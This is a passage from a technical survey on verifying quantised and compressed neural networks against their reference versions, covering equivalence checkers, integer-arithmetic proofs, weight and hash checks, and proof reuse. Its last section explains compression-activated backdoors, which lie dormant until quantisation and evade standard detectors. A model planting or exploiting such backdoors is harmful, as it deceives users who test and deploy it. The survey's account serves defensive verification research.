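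*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, which chooses a pair of matching neurons and considers separately the cases where the gap between them is positive and negative, instead of splitting on whether a single neuron is on or off. ReLU keeps the output gap between 0 and the input gap d. Once the sign of d is fixed, those two limits are straight lines, so the verifier no longer needs the looser sloping bounds.

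Fukuda and colleagues compared the two strategies on 817 problems. A simpler tool solved 115 of them without splitting. The table shows how many more each strategy solved. For single neurons, it gives the better of two versions.

| Networks | Splitting gaps | Splitting single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 67 | 12 |
| Digits, fully connected | 54 | 27 |
| Digits, convolutional | 27 | 8 |
| Traffic signs | 33 | 24 |
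| CIFAR-10 photographs | 23 | 31 |

Even with SABRE's splitting, 498 of the 817 problems remained unsolved. Splitting only the gaps also makes the method incomplete, because some approximation errors for individual neurons never go away.

The CIFAR-10 result may matter most for compressed networks. When the two inputs could differ by only 1/256 of the brightness range, splitting single neurons solved 16 problems and splitting gaps solved 5. At 3/256, splitting single neurons solved 4 and splitting gaps solved 8. Fukuda and colleagues conclude that splitting gaps is less effective when the gaps are small. In an equivalence problem, the gap starts at zero and may stay small after light quantisation, so splitting single neurons could be the better choice.

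## Proof for networks that run in integer arithmetic

Most of the proofs so far treat a quantised network as an ordinary ReLU network whose weights lie on a grid. This is accurate if the hardware converts the weights back to floating point before using them. But many chips save energy by working in integers throughout, and they also round each neuron's output and clip it if it is too large for the available bits. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic on rounded weights leaves out both steps.

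### What rounding between layers adds

In the small example pair, the reference network computes 1.96 · ReLU(1.04x) and the altered network computes 2.0 · ReLU(1.0x). Suppose the hardware stores the hidden value as a 4-bit code from 0 to 15, where each step represents 0.1, so the largest value it can hold is 1.5.

| Input x | Gap with rounded weights only | Stored hidden value | Gap in integer arithmetic |
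|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.0207 | 0.5 | 0.1007 |
| 0.56 | 0.0215 | 0.6 | −0.0585 |
| 0.94 | 0.0361 | 0.9 | 0.1161 |
| 2 | 0.0768 | 1.5 | 1.0768 |

When only the weights are rounded, the two networks are ε-equivalent with ε = 0.04 for x between −1 and 1. The integer version breaks that bound at x = 0.54. Its output on this interval is a step function with 11 levels, while the real-valued version's output has two straight pieces, so a solver that splits the problem into cases has many more cases to check.

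Rounding errors also add up across a neuron's inputs. With a step of 0.1, each weight is off by at most 0.05, so a neuron with 100 inputs between 0 and 1 may be off by up to 5. The error reaches 5 only if every input is 1 and every weight is off by 0.05 in the same direction. Random, independent errors mostly cancel, and the total error then has a standard deviation of about 0.29 if every input is 1, or about 0.17 if the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

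A verifier can prove a bound lower than 5 for the error from the weights, because it has both versions of each weight and can calculate the errors exactly. If they are spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, the worst inputs (1 wherever the error is positive, 0 elsewhere) produce a total error of about 1.25. The error from rounding between layers is harder to bound because it changes with the input. If 100 neurons each round their output by up to 0.05 and feed the next neuron through weights of 1, the verifier again has to allow for an error of 5, unless it can work out which combinations of rounding errors are possible.

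### Bit-exact proofs

One solution is to describe the integer arithmetic itself to the solver. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) did this for networks with several bits per weight in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, extending the earlier work on binarised networks. Their encoding represents each number as a string of bits and follows the hardware step by step, including the shift that cuts off the lowest bits of each sum and the cap at which the hardware clips large results.

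The order of the additions greatly affected solving time. Hardware usually adds the products one after another to a running total. Giacobbe and colleagues instead split each sum in half, then split the halves, and so on. The total is the same either way as long as nothing overflows, but splitting the sums cut the median time for a 6-bit digit classifier from 3 hours 25 minutes to 18 minutes. With the original order, no version with more bits finished within 16 hours. Of the four solvers they tried, only Boolector could handle even 6 bits.

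They used the method to test the robustness of a classifier with 890 neurons, including its 784 inputs. The classifier is robust on an image if it still gives the image the same class when every pixel may change by one or two grey levels. They compared the results on 244 images with those of Reluplex, which verified the real-valued network.

| Bits | Accuracy | Robust images | Robust only in real arithmetic | Robust only after quantisation | Median time |
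|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% | 3.3% | 18 min |
| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% | 1.6% | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 8 h 58 min |

The fourth column shows the dangerous cases, where the proof about the real-valued network gives false reassurance. Most of the 25% at 6 bits is probably ordinary loss of accuracy, since that network misclassified over a quarter of the images even with unchanged pixels. At 10 bits, the real-valued proof was wrong for only two images. A fifth of the counterexamples that Reluplex found for the real-valued network failed against the 10-bit version.

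The share of robust images never fell as the number of bits rose, but some individual images were robust at 7 bits and open to attack at 9 and 10. Rounding causes this. For example, 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one fractional bit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three (rounding ties upwards). If the network changes class at 0.3, the one-bit and three-bit versions agree with the exact value and the two-bit version doesn't. A proof for a 10-bit or 6-bit network therefore can't replace a proof for the 8-bit network that an engineer deploys.

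Giacobbe and colleagues also put two copies of one network into a single query. The network predicted students' mathematics scores, and they used the query to search for two students who differed only in gender but received very different predictions. The largest possible difference was 15 points in the 10-bit version of the network and 22 points in the 6-bit version. The average error on test data stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points throughout, so measuring only that error would have missed the change.

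The method reached its limit on a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons. At 6 bits, it proved robustness for 99% of the tested images, but at 7 bits or more it never finished. Later encodings based on integer programming are faster but have the same underlying problem.

### Whether integers make the problem harder

An integer network with bounded inputs has a finite number of possible inputs, though for images there are still far too many to try.

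Henzinger and colleagues proved in 2021 that verifying quantised networks can be PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, with no limit on time. Most computer scientists believe that it contains problems harder than any in NP. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that the 2021 result does not mean that quantisation itself makes verification harder, although many readers interpreted it that way.

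Verification is NP-complete for networks whose weights are already in a particular number format, just as it is for real-valued networks. A counterexample to the equivalence of two networks can still be checked by running both on it, so the same limit applies to comparing them. The networks that encode the logic puzzles used to prove hardness need only the weights 0, ±½ and ±1, which any useful format can represent exactly.

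The higher complexity requires two conditions. First, the number format must be part of the question. It takes only seven digits to specify a width of 1,000,000 bits, but each number is then a million bits long, so a counterexample can be exponentially longer than the question. Second, the property must refer to individual bits instead of using only linear inequalities. Alsmann and colleagues prove that the problem is then PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers. For floating point with an exponent of unlimited width, they leave a gap between the known lower and upper bounds.

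ε-equivalence and Top-1 equivalence need only linear inequalities, and engineers normally know whether their chip uses 8 bits or 16. For them, the 2026 results remove a theoretical objection to verifying the integer network directly. They don't promise fast proofs.

Other architectures can be harder to verify. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025) proves the result in its title for networks that take a graph as input, such as a molecule's atoms and bonds. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) includes trials on a network with one layer of width 5 and 8-bit weights.

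### QEBVerif

A bit-vector formula contains no real numbers, so it can't directly compare an integer network with its real-valued reference. Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*, built a tool for that comparison. It takes an input, a radius r, a tolerance ε and both networks, and tries to prove that

|altered score of class g − reference score of class g| < ε

for every input whose integer codes differ from the given ones by at most r. Here g is the class that the reference network chooses at the centre of the region.

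This is weaker than ε-equivalence in two ways. It covers only one score, so another class's score could still rise enough to change the prediction. It also assumes both networks receive inputs on the integer grid, so the bound excludes the error from rounding a real measurement to that grid.

QEBVerif first passes the gap through the networks layer by layer, as the real-valued tools do, but with an extra term for rounding. For one connection, the rule is:

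new gap = altered weight × old gap + change in weight × reference value + change in bias ± half a step

A neuron with several connections adds the half step only once, because the hardware rounds only the total. The activation step also has 18 combinations to cover instead of nine. The reference neuron still has three possible states, but the altered neuron has six, because its range may lie below zero, between zero and the cap, or above the cap, or it may cross zero, the cap or both.

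The worked example from Zhang and colleagues has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, with 4-bit weights and hidden values in steps of 0.25. With r = 3, each input can take seven values, so there are only 49 possible input pairs. Running both networks on all 49 gives the true range below.

| Method | Altered output minus reference output |
|---|---|
| Separate range for each network | −0.354 to 0.330 |
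| QEBVerif's gap intervals | −0.245 to 0.118 |
| True range | −0.152 to 0.002 |

Rounding the hidden values accounts for about three quarters of the width of the gap intervals before the activation step. On a smaller region, with r = 1, the true error is at most 0.067, but it would be at most 0.044 if only the weights were rounded.

A second version of the propagation writes the bounds as formulas in the inputs, so more of the error can cancel. The table shows how many of 25 tasks each version proved on one ACAS Xu network with r = 3, for tolerances between 0.05 and 0.4.

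| Bits | Separate ranges | Gap intervals | Formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Formulas work very well at 8 bits but fail completely at 4, where the rounding errors are large and grow from layer to layer. At 4 bits, their intervals were 146 wide on average, against 0.70 for the other two methods. Even at 8 bits, they proved only five of the 25 tasks on wider regions (r = 26).

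If propagation fails, QEBVerif writes both networks and the violation as a mixed-integer program and passes it to a solver, as in the encodings for real-valued pairs. It adds the gap bounds for the hidden neurons as extra constraints. This second stage makes the method complete. With a limit of one hour per task, propagation alone settled 60.19% of 2,700 tasks. Adding the solver raised this to 85.67%, and the extra constraints raised it to 88.59%.

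The networks in the study had 310 to 4,890 neurons, including inputs and outputs, and used 4 to 10 bits. Zhang and colleagues tested the largest, a digit classifier with four layers of 1,024 neurons, only with propagation. At 8 bits, this method proved 27 of 150 tasks, taking about four and a half minutes each.

The ACAS Xu tasks can be solved more simply by running both networks on every allowed input. Five inputs with r = 3 allow 7^5, or 16,807, combinations, and even r = 13 allows only about 14 million. An ordinary computer could test all of those in minutes and find the exact largest error. The full space of 8-bit inputs has about 1.1 trillion combinations, which would probably take one modern graphics card hours. QEBVerif is more useful for the digit classifiers, whose 784 inputs rule out such a search.

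### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) try to improve the propagation stage. They treat rounding and clipping as one staircase function and enclose it between two parallel lines. This adds one new error factor per neuron to the zonotope, instead of the two added by handling the steps separately. A slower version also adds constraints, such as that the output can't be negative, and uses linear programming to tighten the final bounds.

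They compared both versions with QEBVerif's formulas on ten ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits. The table gives the average width of the error intervals.

| Radius r | Zonotopes | Zonotopes with constraints | QEBVerif's formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

Plain zonotopes took about 2 milliseconds per problem, compared with 0.38 seconds for the constrained version and 0.56 seconds for QEBVerif's formulas. The constrained version gives the tightest average bounds on small regions but not on large ones. These networks' scores lie roughly between −0.5 and 0.5, so even the tightest average bound in the table is too wide for a useful certificate.

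The likely reason is that Debbas and colleagues propagate a zonotope through each network separately and then subtract the results. At r = 19, their bounds hardly changed between 6 and 10 bits, although the real quantisation error must shrink as precision rises. Most of the bounds' width therefore seems to come from approximating each network, the problem that differential verification was designed to avoid. A natural next attempt would be to include the round-and-clip step in VeryDiff's gap zonotope.

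*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the combination of propagation and mixed-integer programming to changes in the stored weights. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight can turn 85 into −43. An 8-bit ACAS Xu network has about 106,000 bits that an attacker could flip, and flipping each one gives a different altered network. The paper's tool, BFAVerifier, replaces a weight with the range of values it could take after an attack, to check many of these networks together.

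BFAVerifier was up to 30 times faster than verifying each altered network separately. The experiments covered networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons, 4 to 8 bits per weight and up to four flipped bits. BFAVerifier proves that a property such as robustness survives the change, but it doesn't prove that the scores stay close. It also assumes floating-point arithmetic between layers, so it doesn't cover fully integer networks.

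### Choosing new bit widths after a failed check

A failed equivalence check leaves the engineer with a compressed network that isn't good enough. One option is to compress it less. Matos, Bessa and colleagues (2022), in *CEG4N*, automate this in a loop:

1. A search program chooses a number of bits for each layer, using as few in total as possible, such that the quantised network agrees with the reference on a stored list of inputs.
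2. A verifier checks whether the two networks are Top-1 equivalent on chosen regions.
3. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the program adds it to the list and returns to the first step. If the proof succeeds, the loop ends.

Running a candidate on the stored inputs takes very little time, so each counterexample quickly rules out every set of bit widths that fails on it. Without this filter, a network with seven layers and about 50 options per layer would have roughly a trillion combinations to verify. The loop stops without a solution if the networks still disagree when every layer has the maximum of 52 bits.

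Matos and colleagues list 14 runs, of which 12 finished. The ACAS Xu networks ended up with 5 to 14 bits per layer, and the other networks with 2 to 4. In the two runs that timed out, all 784 pixels of a digit could vary. The same classifiers passed when at most ten pixels could vary.

Every CEG4N run that finished needed only one iteration because the first choice of bit widths passed, so the experiments never tested whether counterexamples help the search. The verified regions were also small, each centred on a single sample, with one sample per class. One digit classifier fell from 91.98% to 86.7% accuracy even though it had passed the equivalence check around its ten samples. GPFQ, a quantisation method with no equivalence check, lost only 0.69 percentage points on the same classifier, but it did much worse than CEG4N on small networks for classifying flowers and seeds. CEG4N also rounds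 only the weights, and its verified programs use double-precision arithmetic between layers.

### Retraining after a failed check

The other option is to keep the number format and change the weights. Mo and colleagues merge the two networks and compute the largest difference in each output over an input region. They then retrain the compressed network towards slightly corrected outputs:

new target = current altered output + largest difference / α

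A larger α gives smaller corrections. After each round of retraining, the method recomputes the largest differences. It stops once they fall to two thirds of their original size, or after ten rounds.

The test used a digit classifier with 218,058 parameters. Quantisation reduced its size from 855 KB to 226 KB and its accuracy from 98% to 91%. Repair with α = 10 restored the accuracy to 98% without making the file larger. Near each of ten randomly chosen images, the largest difference between the original and quantised networks, averaged over the outputs, was between 0.42 and 0.83 before repair and between 0.06 and 0.15 after it.

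The computed difference is a better stopping rule than accuracy because it covers a whole region around each image. It is less clear that the corrections themselves restored the accuracy. QEBVerif's 8-bit digit classifiers lost less than 0.2 points of accuracy without any repair, so a loss of seven points suggests that the original compression was poor, and ordinary retraining might also have recovered it. Mo and colleagues don't report that comparison. Their calculation also handles only linear layers and ReLUs, so it would miss errors from rounding between layers. Retraining can change the network's output for any input, so a repaired network needs new proofs for any other region that an engineer had already certified.

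## The case for checking the conversion, or the safety property, instead of the pair

All the methods so far compare the behaviour of two networks. An engineer can avoid this comparison in two ways. If a known procedure is supposed to have produced the altered network from the reference, the engineer can check that it did. If the network's job is to keep an aircraft safe, the engineer can prove that the altered network does so, regardless of what the reference network would do.

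### Hashes, signatures and rebuilding

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single bit gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. An engineer who records the fingerprint of an approved network can therefore detect any later change to the file. The sensitive samples in VerIDeep can detect changes when the owner can't read the deployed file, but they can miss some that a hash would reveal.

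To add a digital signature, the person who approves the file signs its hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm who signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. The signature doesn't show that the signer was right to approve the file.

Quantisation changes nearly every byte, so the hash of the altered network has no visible relation to the hash of the reference. An independent party can connect the two by starting from a reference file with the right hash, running the same quantiser with the same settings and comparing the result with the deployed file. This works well for plain rounding, which gives the same answer every time. It is much harder after retraining, because the examples may come in a random order and a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order on each run.

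### Checking each weight

A checker that has both files can also test every stored weight against its source. Suppose a row has the weights 0.70, 0.26 and −0.13, and the 4-bit format from earlier stores them with scale 0.1 as the codes 7, 3 and −1. Each restored value must lie within 0.05 of its source. If someone changes the second code to 2, the check fails because the restored weight is 0.2, which is off by 0.06.

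The checker must also test the scale. With a scale of 2.0 and the codes 0, 0 and 0, every weight is rounded correctly to its grid, but the whole row becomes zero. Under the rule that matches the largest weight to the end of the grid, the scale must be 0.70/7, or 0.1. Once the checker has confirmed that, only the rounding of exact ties can vary.

This check needs one division and one comparison per weight, so it should take only minutes even for a model with billions of weights. It doesn't work for quantisers that round some weights to a value other than the nearest one to cancel errors elsewhere in the layer. For those, the checker has to rebuild the whole file.

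### Removing only what is provably redundant

Some kinds of compression leave the network's function exactly the same over the input region. If a neuron outputs zero for every input in the region, deleting it changes nothing. If a neuron is always on there, it only passes its sum along, so engineers can sometimes merge it with others. In the small example pair, the reference neuron is on for every x between 0 and 1, so 1.96 · ReLU(1.04x) can become 2.0384x, with no hidden layer. The region matters because at x = −1 the simplified version gives −2.0384, while the reference network gives 0.

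Serra, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, looked for such neurons with a mixed-integer solver. It is hard to prove that a neuron never changes state, but two inputs can show that it does. Their algorithm therefore runs the training set through the network first, which rules out most neurons in seconds. The solver then searches for inputs that put the remaining neurons into states not yet seen. When it proves that no such input exists, the neurons not yet ruled out are all stable. An older method solved separate problems for each neuron and took 83 times as long at the median on digit classifiers.

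Exact compression removed about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections from sufficiently large digit classifiers, and up to 56% of the connections from classifiers for the CIFAR-10 photographs. These networks had been trained with a penalty on large weights, set at a level that did not reduce accuracy. Without the penalty, exact compression could remove almost nothing.

Pruning by weight size would have kept 18% of these removable connections at the same pruning ratio, because a connection's importance doesn't always match the size of its weight.

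The largest networks in the study had two layers of 800 neurons or five layers of 100, and many runs reached the three-hour limit. Using the training set instead of the solver to identify stable neurons would take far less computation, but the compression would no longer be exact. On the three datasets that Serra and colleagues used, about 1% of the neurons that looked stable on the training set changed state on the test images.

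### Two programs for one large model

Large models also go through conversions meant only to make them run faster. Hugging Face's Transformers library contains standard implementations of many language models, while vLLM is a program for serving them quickly. The two can run the same weights through quite different sequences of operations. For example, vLLM may store a matrix in transposed form or combine several operations into one.

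Zhan, Xia and Hu (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, present a tool called Emerge that checks whether two such programs compute the same function. It starts with the computation graph of each program, a diagram of its operations and the data that flows between them. It then works from the inputs towards the outputs:

1. It matches the inputs and weights of the two graphs, allowing for differences such as a transposed matrix.
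2. Wherever both graphs apply the same operation to matching inputs, it marks the results as equal.
3. When it gets stuck, it looks for places where the two programs produced the same numbers in a trial run, and proposes a general rule that would explain the match.
4. It tests the rule, and if the rule passes, applies it throughout both graphs.

Under one such rule, two differently named operations for "multiply by a matrix and add a bias" are equal if the second matrix is the transpose of the first. An SMT solver can prove rules that only rearrange data or do simple arithmetic. Emerge relies on random tests for operations whose inner workings the solver can't represent.

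Emerge matched the two versions of every model in a benchmark of five model families. This took 11 seconds for a GPT-2 model with 70 million parameters and 350 seconds for a Mistral model with 12 billion. The solver proved 64 of the 86 rules used in the five full-model comparisons, but the other 22 only passed tests, so the result is strong evidence of equality rather than a complete proof.

The tool also found 10 of 13 known bugs and eight new ones, all of which developers confirmed. In one case, vLLM had left out a scaling step that the first Qwen models apply to long inputs. A comparison on short prompts would have missed this. Emerge can also miss bugs because of its inputs, since it covers only the operations that its trial inputs trigger. Two of the three bugs it missed were in branches that those inputs never reached.

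Zhan and colleagues do not compare a model with a compressed version. A quantised model computes a different function from the original, so no valid rule can make the two graphs equal. One could instead check every weight against its source, then use a tool like Emerge to show that the deployed program computes what the rounded weights imply. Emerge would need stricter settings for this. By default it treats numbers as matching if they agree to within about 0.01, so slightly altered weights might pass as the originals.

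### Checking an outsourced run

Even with the right file and program, a customer who rents computing power can't see what the provider runs. Repeating the calculation and comparing hashes of the outputs doesn't work, because different graphics processors give slightly different results.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) replaces exact equality with a tolerance for each operation in the network. The model's owner first publishes hashes of the weights and the computation graph, along with the tolerances, which come from running the model on several kinds of processor. A program builds a Merkle tree from the weights by hashing each block of them, then hashing the results together in groups until one hash remains. The provider can later prove that any one block belongs to the published model by supplying a few hashes.

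The provider runs the model and publishes a hash of the model, the input and the output. Anyone can repeat the run and challenge the result. In a dispute, the provider splits the calculation into parts, and the challenger picks the first part whose output is out of tolerance. They repeat this until they reach a single operation. With two parts per round, calculations of 1,000 to 5,000 operations needed 11 to 13 rounds. The last operation is small enough to check directly, either against a theoretical limit on rounding error or by a vote among people who recompute it.

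Yao and colleagues tested four models, the largest being Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The settings that keep runs as repeatable as possible slowed them by only 0.3%. In a dispute, the challenger had to do between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much computation as one ordinary run.

The researchers also attacked their own system by trying to change intermediate values enough to alter the final answer while staying within tolerance. None of these attacks succeeded against the measured tolerances, and honest providers never failed the check. For the language models, the theoretical limits were 100 to 1,000 times looser, and up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded against them.

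A provider that secretly served a quantised copy should be easy to detect. Differences between processors on Qwen3-8B were mostly around one part in 100,000 or less, and rounding to 8 bits causes much larger errors.

The system depends on someone checking the results and on most voters being honest. Fines discourage cheating but don't make it impossible. If 5% of results are checked, the fine has to be more than 20 times what the provider saves by cheating. If the owner publishes the hash of a quantised model, a successful check shows only that the provider ran that model.

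### Why these checks reach large models

Emerge took six minutes on a model almost 90 times the size of VGGNet16, the largest network in the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe. Its result also isn't limited to the neighbourhood of one input.

A behavioural proof has to deal with combinations of neuron states, whose number can double with each unstable neuron. A conversion check goes through the weights or operations instead, and relies on the fact that equal operations on equal inputs give equal outputs. The work still grows with the size of the model, and for Emerge it can grow with the square of the number of operations, but it doesn't double with every neuron.

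Anyone worried about tampering during conversion has a strong reason to check the converted file weight by weight instead of checking equivalence. An equivalence certificate for a hundred small regions doesn't cover the rest of the input space, so an attacker could change the network's behavior there. A weight-by-weight check leaves almost nowhere in the file to hide such a change.

But an honest conversion can still change behaviour. Nobody tampered with the language models whose answers flipped in the tests by Dutta and colleagues, or with the jet classifier that lost some of its channels. An adversary can even craft a reference network so that honest conversion activates a backdoor. A rounding check would pass in all of these cases, because it establishes which network is running but doesn't measure how much that network's behaviour has changed.

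### Proving the safety property again

Engineers often care more about whether the new network is safe than about whether it agrees with the original. An equivalence check can be too strict for this purpose. Requiring exact agreement would have ruled out the first ACAS Xu network, even though it did better in simulated encounters than the table it approximated. The check can also be too lenient, because a network that faithfully copies the reference network's mistakes will pass.

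A proof about one network is also usually easier than a proof about two, since it involves half as many neurons. Sometimes it gives the same result. Suppose an engineer has already proved that the reference network chooses "turn left" everywhere in a region. To prove Top-1 equivalence there, the engineer only has to prove that the altered network also chooses "turn left" everywhere in the region, so the query can leave out the reference network.

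One drawback is that every new version needs its own proof, so an engineer who tries ten levels of compression has to run the verifier ten times. Several tools reduce this work by reusing parts of earlier proofs.

### Reusing the old proof

A verifier builds a tree by splitting a problem into cases, then splitting those cases again. Rounding the weights slightly usually leaves the useful splits the same, even though all the numbers change.

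*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) introduces IVAN, a tool that saves this tree and uses it as the starting point for the altered network. In the paper's small example, a fresh proof needs nine bound calculations, four of which only show that a case needs splitting. Starting from the five final cases avoids those four. IVAN also drops splits that helped little the first time, which reduces the total to three.

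IVAN uses the old proof only to guide the new one. It recalculates the bounds for every case with the new weights, and splits a case further if the new bounds don't prove it. Unhelpful splits from the old proof can therefore waste time, but they can't cause a false proof. The two networks must have the same structure.

FANC, an earlier tool from the same line of research, transfers proofs by storing shapes that describe sets of values at an intermediate layer and reusing them as templates for several compressed versions of the network. If all the values that reach that layer fall inside a shape already known to lead to safe outputs, the verifier can stop there.

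*MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) extends proof reuse to pruned networks. Its tool records why each case in the old proof was impossible and reduces the reason to the fewest neuron states that still produce a contradiction. For example, if a case assumes that three neurons are off, but the first being off is enough to rule out a violation, the tool keeps only the first. It then checks whether each reduced reason still holds in the compressed network. If one does, the verifier can skip every case that contains those neuron states.

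When ACAS Xu networks were quantised, at least 90% of the reasons in every proof still held. The effect of pruning was less predictable. When 20% of the connections in small digit classifiers were removed, about half of the proofs kept at least 80% of their reasons, but a sixth kept no more than 20%.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* by Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) also stores impossible combinations of neuron states, but for a series of questions about one unchanged network. If a combination is impossible in one input region, it is impossible in any region inside it, so the verifier can reuse that result without checking again. Once the weights change, the stored combinations are no longer guaranteed to be impossible. The method could still help an engineer prove many properties of the altered network after compression.

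| Tool | What changed | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|
| IVAN | Weights of digit and photograph classifiers | 2.4 times |
| IVAN | Weights of ACAS Xu networks | 3.8 times |
| MUC-G4 | ACAS Xu networks, quantised | 14.1 times |
| MUC-G4 | Small digit classifiers, pruned | 9.2 times |
| Learned conflicts | Size of the input region | 1.35 times |
| Learned conflicts | Region split into smaller parts | 1.92 times |

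MUC-G4's figures look the most impressive, but Li and Li compared it with a basic solver they wrote themselves, to isolate the effect of reuse. Ugare and colleagues measured IVAN against leading verifiers of the time, and its best single result was a 43-fold speedup. Reuse made MUC-G4 much slower than starting from scratch on three of the pruned digit problems.

These savings are useful to someone who can already verify the reference network. They don't make it possible to verify much larger networks, because they depend on reusing an existing proof.

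### One proof for a whole range of weights

Another way to avoid repeated proofs is to use a single proof of the property that covers every network whose weights stay close to the originals. *ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) replaces each chosen weight with an interval and calculates all the outputs that the resulting networks could produce. If all of those outputs satisfy the property, so does any compressed network whose weights lie within the intervals.

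In the small example with x = 1, if the inner weight of the reference network varies by 0.05 in either direction, from 0.99 to 1.09, the output lies between 1.9404 and 2.1364. This range is exact because the output changes in proportion to the one unknown weight. If the outer weight also varies by 0.05, the formula multiplies two unknowns, which ModelStar's linear shapes can't represent exactly. ModelStar is therefore exact for a fixed input when one layer changes, but uses a set slightly larger than the exact one when several do.

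Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (*NNV3*, 2026) tested ModelStar on a digit classifier with five hidden layers. They let all the weights in one layer vary by 0.2% of that layer's range, about the rounding error of 8-bit storage. ModelStar proved that 69 of 100 test images would still be classified correctly, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The other 31 may be safe too, because a proof can fail when the computed bound is too loose, even if no allowed weight change causes an error.

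Compression normally rounds every layer. Tumlin and colleagues note that changing several layers, or very wide ones, makes the calculation much slower. Their tool also doesn't model integer arithmetic between layers, so it covers only the rounding of the weights.

If a quantised network already exists, running it is a simpler way to find out how it classifies one image. ModelStar is more useful when nobody knows the exact weights in advance, for example because the engineer hasn't chosen a rounding method or because analogue hardware stores weights imprecisely. Its guarantee also holds if someone deliberately picks the worst weights within the intervals. It doesn't cover changes outside the intervals, such as flipping the top bit of a weight. Zhang and colleagues designed BFAVerifier to check that kind of attack.

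### What a list of properties leaves out

The main objection to proving safety properties is that no list of them is ever complete. The standard benchmark for ACAS Xu has ten properties, most of which apply to only some of the 45 networks. Li and Li used the first two because those apply to all 45. The first property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. A network that scored every advisory zero in every situation would satisfy it.

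The problem is worse for image classifiers, because nobody can write a formula for which images show a seven. Researchers instead prove that the classifier's answer doesn't change near particular images, which leaves most of the input space without any requirement. For language models, hardly any of the behaviour users care about has a formal definition.

Equivalence checking avoids this problem by using the reference network as the specification. An ε-equivalence certificate can cover an unusual situation that the reference handles well, even if nobody thought to write a property for it. An engineer who can state some safety requirements precisely still has good reason to prove those directly on the altered network and use equivalence for the rest.

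## How an adversary can make compression change behaviour

An engineer who compresses a network honestly can still set off a backdoor that someone else planted. A compression-activated backdoor is dormant in the reference network and becomes active after quantisation, pruning or a similar change. The attacker only has to publish the reference network, for example on a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face. Users test it, find nothing wrong and compress it to fit their hardware. The attacker needs no access to the users' computers or compression software.

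### Many originals, one compressed network

Rounding discards information, so many networks round to the same one. In the small example pair, rounding to one decimal place turns the weights 1.04 and 1.96 into 1.0 and 2.0. Any inner weight between 0.95 and 1.05 and any outer weight between 1.95 and 2.05 round to the same values. At x = 1, the original networks in this range have outputs from about 1.85 to 2.15, but the compressed network outputs 2.0.

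Suppose a system raises an alarm whenever a network's output exceeds 1.9. The original network, with weights 0.96 and 1.96, outputs 1.88 at x = 1, so there is no alarm. The compressed version outputs 2.0 and sets off the alarm, although both weights were rounded correctly.

A language model has billions of weights, and each can change within its rounding interval without affecting the compressed model. An attacker can therefore look for an original that behaves well in tests but rounds to a harmful model.

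### From image classifiers to language models

Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) tested this on image classifiers in *Qu-ANTI-zation*. Their trigger, a white square in the corner of a photograph, was meant to make the network choose a particular class. On CIFAR-10, it worked 9–29% of the time at full precision, depending on the network. A network without a backdoor would probably choose that class about 10% of the time, because a tenth of the photographs belong to it anyway. At 4 bits, the trigger worked 96–100% of the time. At 8 bits, it worked more than 96% of the time on two of the three networks, but only 30.8% of the time on the third, VGG16, compared with 29.3% at full precision.

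Hong and colleagues also built networks that failed without any trigger. One ResNet18 fell from 93.2% accuracy to 10.0% at 8 bits, which is no better than guessing, while a clean copy lost no accuracy. In another attack, they aimed to make the network misclassify one particular photograph. On VGG16, 8-bit quantisation caused the misclassification in all ten trials, but overall accuracy stayed at 85.6%, so comparing accuracy before and after would not have revealed the attack.

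In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) attacked two standard toolkits, Google's TensorFlow Lite and Facebook's PyTorch Mobile. They tested the attack on three network designs and three image datasets. The trigger had no effect before conversion but worked almost every time after conversion to 8-bit integers. Four well-known backdoor detectors found nothing in the full-precision networks, and two of them missed the backdoor even after quantisation. The TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that it couldn't fix the problem by adjusting the software, because the weakness comes from quantising trained networks in general.

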